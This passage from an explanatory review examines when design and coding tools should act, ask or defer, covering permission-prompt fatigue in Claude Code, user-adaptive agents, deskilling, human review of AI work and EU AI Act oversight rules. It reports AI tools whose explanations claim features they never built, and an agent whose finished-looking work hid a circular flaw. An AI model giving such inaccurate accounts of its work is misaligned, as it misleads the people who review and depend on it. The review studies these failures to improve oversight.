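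The threshold also depends on what the user is doing. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and that being left without help is worse for someone in a hurry. An easy undo lowers the threshold a lot, but only if the user notices the problem. If one click restores the old layout, an unwanted change might be worth 0.7 instead of 0, which would lower the threshold to 25 per cent. *MAESTRO* (2026), a study of an assistant for booking cinema tickets, likewise recommends that software act alone only on steps that users can easily undo.

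### The cost of asking

The software can also ask. Suppose a question lowers the value of the outcome by 0.18, whatever the answer, because it takes the analyst's time and attention. Asking is then worth 0.82 if they want the change and 0.72 if they don't. The software should do nothing if the chance that they want the change is below 30 per cent, ask if it is between 30 and 80 per cent, and act if it is above 80 per cent. If the reduction is twice as large, the two thresholds meet at 60 per cent and asking is never the best choice. The size of the reduction depends partly on how the software asks. In the MAESTRO study, people found feedback burdensome when the assistant spoke it but accepted it as text.

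This calculation assumes that users read the question and answer it correctly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports evidence that they often don't. Claude Code is a programming agent whose users approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, so each question seems to make later ones less useful. An automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

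The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic sells the product it was testing. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant confirmation prompts don't keep people safe, but points out that the automatic check still missed 11 per cent of the commands. Design tools also have fewer clearly wrong actions for such a check to catch.

Users of Anthropic's Claude Code rejected 39 per cent of the plans it showed them, a much higher share than for single commands. Plans may be wrong more often than single commands, but the difference still suggests that a poster tool should ask the analyst one question about the overall layout rather than thirty about the position of each element.

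### The pull of a default

LookOut users could replace its default utilities with their own, or set the two thresholds directly. But a setting helps only the people who change it, and evidence from ChatGPT suggests that few people may do so. ChatGPT users used to pick a model from a menu. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI added a router, software that decides whether a question needs a quick answer or a slower model that reasons first. Willison (2025) quotes figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, showing that the share of users who used a reasoning model each day rose from under 1 to 7 per cent on the free plan, and from 7 to 24 per cent on the Plus subscription. Some of the new reasoning users may have come to try GPT-5, but many had evidently never chosen a reasoning model themselves.

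That December, OpenAI went back to a fixed default for free users and those on the cheapest subscription. They now got the quick model unless they chose otherwise, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The maker pays for the computing, so its preferred default may not be the user's. The same conflict can arise with a router. SemiAnalysis' *GPT-5 Ad Monetization and the SuperApp* notes that OpenAI's router could save the company money by sending people to smaller models. If a poster tool decides how many layouts to try, its maker's costs can affect that number without appearing anywhere in the settings.

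Users do change a default that keeps getting in their way. When Claude Code asked for approval by default, 62 per cent of its users had at some point turned the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. By June 2026, almost half of those who ran it from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Programmers are used to writing such rules, which may partly explain the contrast with ChatGPT. But people who see a permission request are also reminded that they can change the default, whereas ChatGPT users don't see the better answer that another model would have given. A design tool that picks the layout without telling the user is more like ChatGPT in this respect.

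In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. It didn't change the setting for users who had pinned a different one. This preserves explicit choices, but it treats users who were happy with the old default the same as those who never opened the settings.

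### What users can settle in advance

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system that runs scientific computing jobs with agents and offers users three levels of agent autonomy. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes. At "approve", the default, it edits files in the user's project freely but asks before making riskier changes or submitting a job. At "autopilot", it never asks. The developers have not yet moved any kind of action to autopilot. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) recommends that agents ask at the start of each session how much autonomy the user will accept, which would save users from having to find the setting themselves.

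A single level of automation is a crude description of what people want. Experienced users of Claude Code give it more freedom but also interrupt it more, a combination that a slider from "less automation" to "more automation" cannot represent. New users let it run without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that this share rises with experience. Anthropic's figures, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), show that new users interrupt it in 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent. Anthropic's interpretation is that users move from approving each action beforehand to watching and stepping in.

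Separate rules for separate actions fit better. The analyst could let the software adjust spacing, forbid it to touch the logo and require it to ask before changing the headline. But people find it hard to make these decisions in advance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cites earlier research in which people who could set standing rules mostly chose "ask", which postponed the decision. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) adds that a permission may not suit the situation in which the agent later uses it. The analyst might let the software shorten text with slogans in mind, then find that it has shortened the clinic's address.

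### What behaviour reveals about a user's wishes

Software that infers how much to do could avoid both the menu that users neglect and the rule that goes out of date. LookOut learned to recognise scheduling messages from about 1,000 examples, half of them relevant, and could keep learning from what its user did. Horvitz also found that people wanted the calendar later when a message was longer, so LookOut waited longer before helping with long messages. When it couldn't identify a meeting time, it did less and just showed the likely week.

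*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a more ambitious assistant, Gumbo, which watches the user's screen. A language model proposes ways to help, then estimates how likely the user is to value each one, how much good it would do, and how bad a needless interruption or a missed chance to help would be. Gumbo applies Horvitz's rule to these estimates. Too many suggestions still got through, because the rule considers each one separately, while the tenth interruption in a minute is worse than the first. The developers therefore added a limit of one suggestion a minute. A remaining weakness is that the probability and the utilities come from the same model, so they can all be wrong if the model is wrong about the user.

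A design tool can also learn from what users do to its work, but the same action can have several causes.

| What the software records | Obvious reading | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| The user edits its work | It made a mistake | The user had a new idea, or is showing it a change to copy elsewhere |
| The user undoes a change | The change was unwelcome | The user is comparing before and after |
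| The user accepts a proposal | They like it | They didn't read it, or fixing it wasn't worth the wait |
| The user watches | They are about to step in | They are learning what it can do, or timing their own work to fit |
| The user leaves it alone | They are satisfied | They are busy |
| The user ignores a suggestion | They don't want such suggestions | They were distracted, or it wasn't urgent |

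Son and colleagues warn that designers who left CLEO alone may have had more pressing work and did not necessarily approve of what it was doing. Suppose a satisfied designer leaves the agent alone in 80 per cent of turns, and a dissatisfied but busy one does so in 60 per cent. If the agent starts by assigning equal probability to each, being left alone once should raise its estimate that the designer is satisfied from 50 per cent to only 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57 per cent. If it treats being left alone as approval, it will take on more work when the designer is least able to correct it.

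More data won't solve this if the software keeps misreading the same signal. It needs either context, such as whether the designer is editing another page, or a clearer signal. Several of CLEO's users wanted to drag the agent's on-screen figure away to make it work elsewhere, or place it beside an element that needed attention. Son and colleagues propose this as a feature but have not tested it. Gumbo lets users read, correct and delete its inferences about them. The analyst could delete "prefers crowded layouts" from such a list if the only evidence was a poster they had accepted in a hurry.

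### Systems that adapt to the user

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent designed to ask only when the user would have stepped in anyway. Before building it, the researchers had 20 people each do 20 web tasks with an agent they could pause or override. They sorted these people into four groups by how often and how late they took over, how much they did, and whether they handed control back. One group rarely stepped in, another took over near the end and kept control, and the other two passed control back and forth with the agent. The sorting method always produces as many groups as the researchers request, so this doesn't prove that there are four kinds of user.

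Guo and colleagues then trained language models to predict at each step whether the user would intervene. The best one was right 85.3 per cent of the time. Always predicting "no" would have been right just as often, because users intervened at only about 37 of the 251 test steps. On a timing score where always predicting "no" gets 0 and perfect prediction gets 1, the trained model got 0.303 and Claude Sonnet 4, an older general model with no special training, got 0.293.

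Even so, sixteen people rated the resulting agent, PlowPilot, 36.8 per cent higher on average than people had rated the earlier version, on questions about effort, control and speed. Only four of the sixteen had used both versions, so most of the comparison is between different people. They may also have liked PlowPilot because it asked less often, whether or not it asked at the right moments. Comparing it with an agent that asked just as rarely but at random would show whether the timing mattered.

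The researchers excluded people who rarely stepped in from the training because they provided almost no interventions to learn from. Yet these users matter most if they were silent for different reasons. Some may have been content with everything the agent did, while others may not have noticed its mistakes.

In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on the reactions of 1,000 invented people, played by a language model, before adapting it to real people. This gives the assistant a starting point for users it knows nothing about. But the results depended on which model played the users. The assistant's decisions about when to speak matched the simulated users' wishes 87.5 per cent of the time when GPT-4.1 played them and 54.6 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4 did.

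Thirty-four real people then judged how an assistant behaved in ten everyday scenes. The assistant adapted after every round of feedback for a third of them, after every other round for another third, and never for the rest. People whose assistant always adapted gave higher average ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction than those whose assistant never did, and the remaining group generally fell in between. Each group had only about eleven people, so the differences may be due to chance, and Xuan and colleagues treat them only as descriptive. Their assistant counts every ignored suggestion as a rejection, which they admit is a rough approximation.

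AI assistants learn slowly from real users because there are few moments when an interruption is worthwhile. *Preference-Driven Online Adaptation for Personalized Interaction Initiation in Proactive AI Assistants* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning from this sparse feedback. An analyst who makes one poster a month would provide even less feedback, so after a year a poster tool might still be unable to predict reliably when to interrupt.

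A tool can take the first step without making users feel less in charge. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), 28 people explored online content with an AI system. Those whose system began by offering options rated their sense of agency at 5.43 on average, compared with 4.07 for those who had to start the conversation themselves. Eleven of the 14 people in the second group would have preferred the AI to start the conversation, and one found the blank box intimidating. The system changed nothing until the user clicked an option, so the user still made the decision. A poster tool could likewise open with three layouts for an analyst who doesn't know where to begin.

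### Help that keeps a beginner a beginner

Horvitz's rule counts only an action's immediate value. The beginner's threshold was 0.5 because they could achieve only 0.1 alone, and each time the software steps in, they miss a chance to practise. If practice would have raised that 0.1 to the analyst's 0.4, the threshold would have risen to 0.6 and the software would have stepped in less often. Instead, the beginner keeps needing help partly because the software keeps giving it, so an adaptive tool can suit a user's current ability and still hold them back.

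The rule can allow for this by giving practice a separate value. If arranging the poster alone is worth 0.1 today and another 0.2 in what the beginner learns, B falls to 0.7 and the threshold rises to about 0.56. The software can't infer from clicks whether 0.2 is right, because a beginner who wants to become a designer may behave the same way as one who needs a single poster by Friday. The beginner would have to indicate how much learning matters to them.

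In *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* (2026), most of the learners who took part wanted an AI system's guidance to adapt to their expertise, but they also wanted to control how it adapted. One group designed a setting for the user's level of experience, with buttons to like or dislike each piece of feedback. Another participant wanted the system to check people's knowledge with questions. Such questions would help beginners who overrate themselves, whereas the like button would teach the system what they enjoy, which may not be what helps them learn.

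A participant in *Mixed-Initiative Context* (2026), a study of how people share the organising of a project with AI, feared ending up with an "empty head" after just clicking "accept". Another believed AI could handle everything. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Xuan and colleagues tested whether their users could do more by themselves afterwards. A trial could have beginners make ten posters with either an adaptive tool or one that steps back on every third poster, and then an eleventh with no help. If the adaptive tool's users made better posters up to the tenth but a worse eleventh, ratings of the tool while they were using it would not have shown that they were less able to work alone.

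## Human oversight when users differ in what they can and want to judge

A beginner who can't make a good poster alone may also be unable to tell whether the tool has made one. Yet the person who asks for a poster is often the only one who checks it. Oversight requires a willingness to check the work, as well as the ability and authority to reject it. People who delegate to save time may not want to check the result, while those who delegate because they doubt their own design judgment may not be able to tell whether to reject it.

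Wanting control is also different from being able to use it. In the Cieran trial, an expert and a beginner both asked to adjust single colours, while another expert asked for more automation. Crossing the wish with the ability gives four situations, each of which needs its own kind of oversight:

| | Can judge the result | Can't judge it reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Wants control | The user edits freely. Software enforces a few fixed rules, and a second person looks for what the user is too close to see. | The user edits within fixed limits and sees a test result after each change. Someone else approves work that other people depend on. |
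| Wants the tool to decide | The tool does the work but stops at two or three important choices, which the user has to examine. | The tool does the work. A qualified reviewer or members of the audience check it, and the user's own approval doesn't count as a check. |

The table combines evidence on delegation, control and judgement, but nobody has tested it as a whole. Ordinary design tools fall short in the case shown in its lower right corner. If the analyst can't see that pale text disappears against a photograph, clicking "approve" shows that they had the chance to object but doesn't catch the fault.

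The same person can belong in different cells for different parts of one poster. The analyst may know exactly which words patients use, but not whether a colour-blind parent can read the coloured panel. Asking people to choose their own cell won't solve this, because users who misjudge their own ability will put themselves in the wrong column. A short test using designs with deliberate faults would be more reliable, if it included the kind of fault that matters for the job.

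### A hidden flaw that most people missed

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched people try to supervise an agent whose work looked finished but contained a serious mistake. The participants were 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each from design, product management, software engineering and data science. Each had 30 minutes to do the same data task with the agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6, while thinking aloud.

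The task came from a real hiring test. Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, but the data didn't record who had left, as the instructions mentioned. Participants therefore had to construct a substitute label, and the agent's usual way of doing so was circular.

Suppose the agent labels everyone who works more than 50 hours a week and rarely meets their manager as "leaving". It then trains a model to predict that label from the same data on working hours and meetings. The model reproduces the agent's rule and scores above 90 per cent, but it has learned nothing about who actually leaves.

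Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw, and none of the 11 noticed it. Four of the six participants with more data-science expertise submitted a flawed model, as did seven of the nine with less. Only two participants, both data scientists, spotted the problem or deliberately avoided it.

Expertise made a bigger difference to how well people could explain the work. When Ma and colleagues asked questions such as what the substitute label consisted of and which data the model used, experts averaged 51 per cent and novices 22 per cent. But three of the eight experts scored zero, including one who had given the whole job to three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

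People who understood more finished less. The seven participants with the highest understanding scores produced work that was 30.4 per cent complete on average, compared with 76.1 per cent for the other eleven. (Two people had built too little for a score.) Two designers handed in fully complete work and scored zero on understanding. How people began the task shows a similar pattern:

| How participants began | People | Average completeness | Average validity |
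|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted the instructions into the agent | 9 | 82% | 51% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and divided up the task | 5 | 18% | 65% |

Some of this trade-off comes from the time limit, since time spent exploring the data left less time to finish. Some may come from the scoring. Ma and colleagues left out questions about stages a participant hadn't reached, so people who had built less had less to explain and fewer chances to make a mistake. One data scientist scored 100 per cent on understanding with work that was 12.5 per cent complete.

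### What people said they would do

Before the task, participants reported how much they trusted AI with data science and how comfortable they were delegating it. Those with more trust were more confident in their output afterwards (rank correlation 0.68) and more satisfied, but their work was not clearly more complete or valid. A reviewer's confidence in a design may therefore reflect their attitude to AI more than the design itself.

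Participants also rated how involved they usually stay when working with an agent, from 1 (the agent works alone) to 5 (the person is fully involved). Two researchers then used the same scale to rate what each person actually did. Novices overstated their involvement by an average of 1.08 points; seven of the twelve overstated it and none understated it. Experts understated theirs by an average of only 0.12 points. After the task, 16 of the 20 participants gave themselves the same rating as before.

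The comparison is a little unfair to the novices, because they described their usual work and then faced an unfamiliar job. But people often use AI design tools for unfamiliar jobs. If a poster tool asks beginners at the start how closely they will supervise it, they will probably supervise it less than they say. One designer in the study had described a human-led way of working, then sent only two prompts in the whole session. The first contained the full task, and in the second the designer asked whether the result met all the requirements.

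A study of 20 people at one company can't establish how often users of design tools miss mistakes, and Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses. It also can't show that delegation caused the lack of understanding, since nobody assigned participants to delegate. The task also differs from much design work, because a circular label is wrong by any expert's standard, while two good designers can disagree about a poster.

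The results are most relevant to faults that are hard to see in a finished design, such as uneven colour steps, a gear that can't carry its load or a button that users can't reach with a keyboard. Design tools can also produce the same kind of circular evidence. If software adjusts a poster until its own readability score is high, then presents that score as evidence that people can read the poster, the score is evidence only that the adjustment worked. A newer model might avoid the mistake in Ma's task, but the user would still have to find any other mistakes it made.

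### Explanations that don't match the design

Users who can't judge a design may rely on the tool's explanation of it. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such explanations match what the tools build. The researchers gave 24 tasks to five tools that make web interfaces from a typed request: ChatGPT, Claude, Bolt, Vercel v0 and Firebase Studio. From the explanations of the 120 results, they extracted every concrete claim, such as a three-column grid or tabs that work from the keyboard, and ignored vague ones, such as "user-friendly".

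Two evaluators then compared each claim with the interface. A claim counted as 1 if the tool had fully implemented it, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all:

fidelity = (full + 0.5 × partial) / all claims

The average fidelity was 0.75, which Imteyaz and colleagues summarise by saying that about one in four stated design reasons don't fully appear in the interface. The true share is probably higher, because a partly implemented claim still earns half a point. For example, if 13 of 20 claims are fully implemented, 4 partly and 3 not at all, fidelity is (13 + 2) / 20 = 0.75, but 7 of the 20 claims, or 35 per cent, aren't fully implemented. The share not implemented at all can't be more than 25 per cent.

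Claims about how an interface behaves were the least reliable, scoring 0.66 compared with 0.79 for structure and 0.81 for visual style. They are also harder for non-experts to check, because someone can see that a column is missing but can notice a missing error message only when something goes wrong.

An accurate explanation doesn't make a design good, either. Each task implied two design principles that the prompt didn't state, such as letting people undo a step or showing them that the system is working. Claude's explanations had the highest fidelity, 0.87, and scored 0.85 for behaviour, but Claude implemented only about 1 of the 16 behavioural principles. ChatGPT implemented the most, 6 of 16, though its explanations were somewhat less accurate. Someone who checked every sentence of Claude's explanations would have found most of them true and still missed what the interfaces lacked.

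The researchers made the tools write plain web code without ready-made components, which may have lowered the scores for principles. That restriction doesn't excuse the false claims, since it didn't dictate what the tools claimed. The researchers didn't test how people read the explanations, so the study can't show how often a false one misleads a reviewer.

Explanations are still useful as lists of claims to test. If a tool describes the clinic's headline as readable from across a corridor, the analyst can print the poster and check it from that distance. If it describes the layout as suited to elderly patients, the analyst can ask for a version for teenagers. If the explanation changes but the layout doesn't, the intended audience probably had little effect on the layout.

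Experts are better able than beginners to judge an AI system's explanation. In *Mapping E-textiles Design Pain Points and Generative AI Opportunities*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) held workshops in Shanghai and Winchester on fabrics with built-in electronics, and analysed what 20 practitioners said. At both sites, practitioners wanted an AI system to give reasons for recommending a material, so that they could compare those reasons with their own experience. One had bought several silver inks and found that the one with the lowest electrical resistance, the obvious choice on paper, wore off the most when rubbed. A practitioner who knows this can immediately reject a recommendation based on lowest resistance, which would probably convince a beginner.

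### Losing the ability to check

A person can also move from the left column of the table to the right without noticing. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that operators of automated systems have to monitor them, and take over when they fail, using skills they no longer practise. In *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025) analysed over 120 articles and 62 Reddit posts with their comments, and found related worries among people who design apps and websites. Many writers were glad to hand over repetitive work, but some feared becoming too dependent on AI, and one doubted that it saved any time once they had checked its output.

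Those are opinions, and Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have written some of the posts. In Liu's workshops, one practitioner worried that if the AI were taken away, "the junior isn't going to have any backup". Liu and colleagues connect this with their earlier experiment on placing sensors in clothing, in which the least experienced designer improved enough with a language model to match the best result by people working alone, while the most experienced designer got worse. This compares two individuals and doesn't show what either could do without the model afterward.

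Researchers have measured work without AI in other fields, with mixed results:

- In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI assistant for help with logic puzzles did worse after losing access to it. Weaker solvers may simply have asked more often.
- *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues. Unrestricted AI help improved pupils' practice but lowered their later scores without it. A version that guided pupils instead largely prevented the harm. The same review cites work by Karny and colleagues that found neither a loss of skill nor a lasting gain.
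- Experienced doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of those done without it afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) warns that the study covered only 19 doctors and that the patients before and after were different.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) argues that the loss of skill depends on how people use an assistant, not only on whether they have one. In its experiment, feedback on people's own thinking led them to hand less of it to the AI. In *SuperSkillsStack* (2026), design students wrote that they treated AI suggestions as starting points and relied on their own knowledge and taste to catch the AI's limitations. These students may have described their habits more favourably than an observer would, as Ma's novices did.

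Oversight depends on skill at judging designs, not making them. Someone who has forgotten how to build a colour map might still see that one is misleading. Choosing among hundreds of AI posters might improve a designer's judgment, though probably not if they never learn which posters worked. None of these studies measured how using AI affects that judgment. Researchers could ask designers to find faults planted in pages before and after six months of work, with half the designers using AI during that time, and compare how many faults each group finds.

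### Checks that don't depend on the user's eye

No single check catches everything that can go wrong with the clinic poster:

| Fault | What would catch it | Why the analyst might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The date is too faint against the panel | Software that measures contrast | They already know the date |
| The tool has shortened the address | A comparison with the agency's records | The short version looks tidier |
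| The child in the photograph holds the inhaler wrongly | An asthma nurse | They see only a good photograph |
| Parents think they need a referral | A few parents | Everyone at the agency knows they don't |

Fixed rules can deal with the first two faults even when no one is paying attention. For example, Cieran spaces its colours evenly, and users can't undo this. For web pages, programs such as axe-core and Lighthouse check accessibility against published standards. But a rule covers only what someone thought to write down, and a page can meet every standard and still confuse a blind visitor.

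A test also has to be independent of whatever made the design. Two of Ma's participants had the agent review its own work or had several agents criticise one another. Both handed in complete work, but neither caught the circular label. A different model may do better, but it can miss the same flaw. Ma and colleagues used one, GPT-5.6 Terra, to suggest scores for the participants' work. Human graders corrected 15 of its 160 scores, mostly those for model validity, where it sometimes missed the circular label too.

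Liu's practitioners wanted to simulate where sensors sit on a garment before testing it on people, but stressed that a simulation can only rule layouts out. A layout that works on a simulated body may fail on real ones. Likewise, software that predicts where people look could reject a poster whose headline nobody would notice, but it couldn't show that parents will understand the headline.

Only parents can show whether parents would misread the poster, and the number needed depends on how common the misunderstanding is. If half of all parents would misread it, the chance that five randomly chosen parents all read it correctly, and the test misses the problem, is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. If one in five would misread it, the chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, and it would take 14 parents to bring it below 5 per cent.

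A qualified reviewer can find faults that the audience wouldn't recognise, such as the inhaler. But expert time is scarce, and one practitioner in Liu's workshops saw it as the real bottleneck because AI makes designs easy to produce while checking them still takes a lot of work. Experts also need to see more than the finished product. After the main task, Ma's participants reviewed a flawed analysis without AI. Seventy per cent noticed a mistake that the text openly described, but nobody noticed that the text misinterpreted a correlation of almost zero, which they could find only by comparing the text with the numbers. A nurse who reviews the heatmap should therefore also get the district rates.

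Showing intermediate choices makes some faults easier to find. If the agent in Ma's task had stopped to show how it constructed the label, the circularity would have been visible in a few lines rather than hidden in a finished notebook. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend smaller steps and compulsory pauses. But a pause helps only users who understand what they are shown. One designer read the agent's output closely but said, "I don't understand it", and her work scored only 38 per cent for validity.

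The analyst can restore the full address with one click before printing, but undo cannot fix the 2,000 posters the agency has already put up. The important checks should therefore come before any irreversible step.

### Approval without checking

Asking for approval more often doesn't make up for these limits. The testers of Claude Code grew less careful as requests piled up, and more requests leave less time for each. If the analyst has ten minutes to check a poster, she can spend five minutes on each of two requests but only 20 seconds on each of thirty.

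Those two requests should come where a mistake would be serious and the analyst can recognise it. For the clinic poster, one could cover the date, address and other facts, and the other could cover the finished page before it goes to the printer. The choice of typeface doesn't need a request. If a mistake would be serious but the analyst can't recognise it, the request should go to somebody else.

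The form of the request also affects whether users check the work. A user can click "approve" without looking at a heatmap, but can't easily answer "Which five districts have the highest rates?" without reading it. A wrong answer means that either the chart has failed or the user has misread it, and either problem is worth catching before publication. Such questions take longer to answer, which is another reason to ask few of them.

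An organisation can find out what its approvals are worth by occasionally planting a fault, such as a wrong date, and removing it before anything goes out. Suppose that 10 per cent of posters contain a serious mistake and that reviewers never reject a good one. If they catch 20 per cent of the faulty posters, the share of approved posters with a mistake is:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80) ≈ 8.2%

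The review has lowered the error rate only from 10 to 8.2 per cent, even though a person has approved every published poster. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of the faulty posters, the rate falls to about 1.1 per cent. The approvals look the same in the records in both cases. Planted faults test only for the kinds of mistake somebody thought to plant, so some should require reviewers to compare the poster with the data.

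### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for human oversight, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
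- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

The law requires separate confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and it allows exceptions even there.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that organisations using high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This duty addresses the lower right corner of the table better than an approval button does, because the organisation has to find someone who can judge the output, who need not be the person who requested it. Willingness to judge is harder to legislate for. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but an aware reviewer may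 still miss faults, and the article doesn't prescribe a test of how many they catch.

Most design tools fall outside these rules. The European Commission's *Article 6* page describes two routes to high-risk status. The first covers AI systems that are certain regulated products, such as lifts, toys or medical devices, or safety components of them, but only if the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. The second covers the uses listed in *Annex III*, which include hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and border control, but not making charts, layouts, images or product designs.

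Whether a design tool counts as high-risk can depend on its intended use. *Annex III* includes systems intended to influence how people vote, so a poster generator sold for that purpose might qualify, while a general one would not. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a safety component as part of the product. On that reading, software that helps an engineer design a gear for a lift is not a safety component, because the software doesn't end up in the lift.

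The draft also states that automating a user's decisions is not in itself a safety function. But a system can count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. The draft's example is software that makes a gas appliance more efficient but could cause carbon monoxide to form if it malfunctioned. By the same logic, software that picks a hospital monitor's colours while the monitor is running might qualify if a poor choice could hide a dangerous reading.

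The oversight rules don't apply yet, even to high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, an amendment adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in *Annex III* and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

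The law doesn't classify charting tools by how much depends on a particular chart. If the health agency uses its heatmap to decide where to send asthma nurses, a colour map that hides the worst district could harm patients. The charting tool would still be outside the high-risk rules, so the agency itself would have to appoint someone who can read the data and give them time to check the heatmap and the authority to stop its publication.
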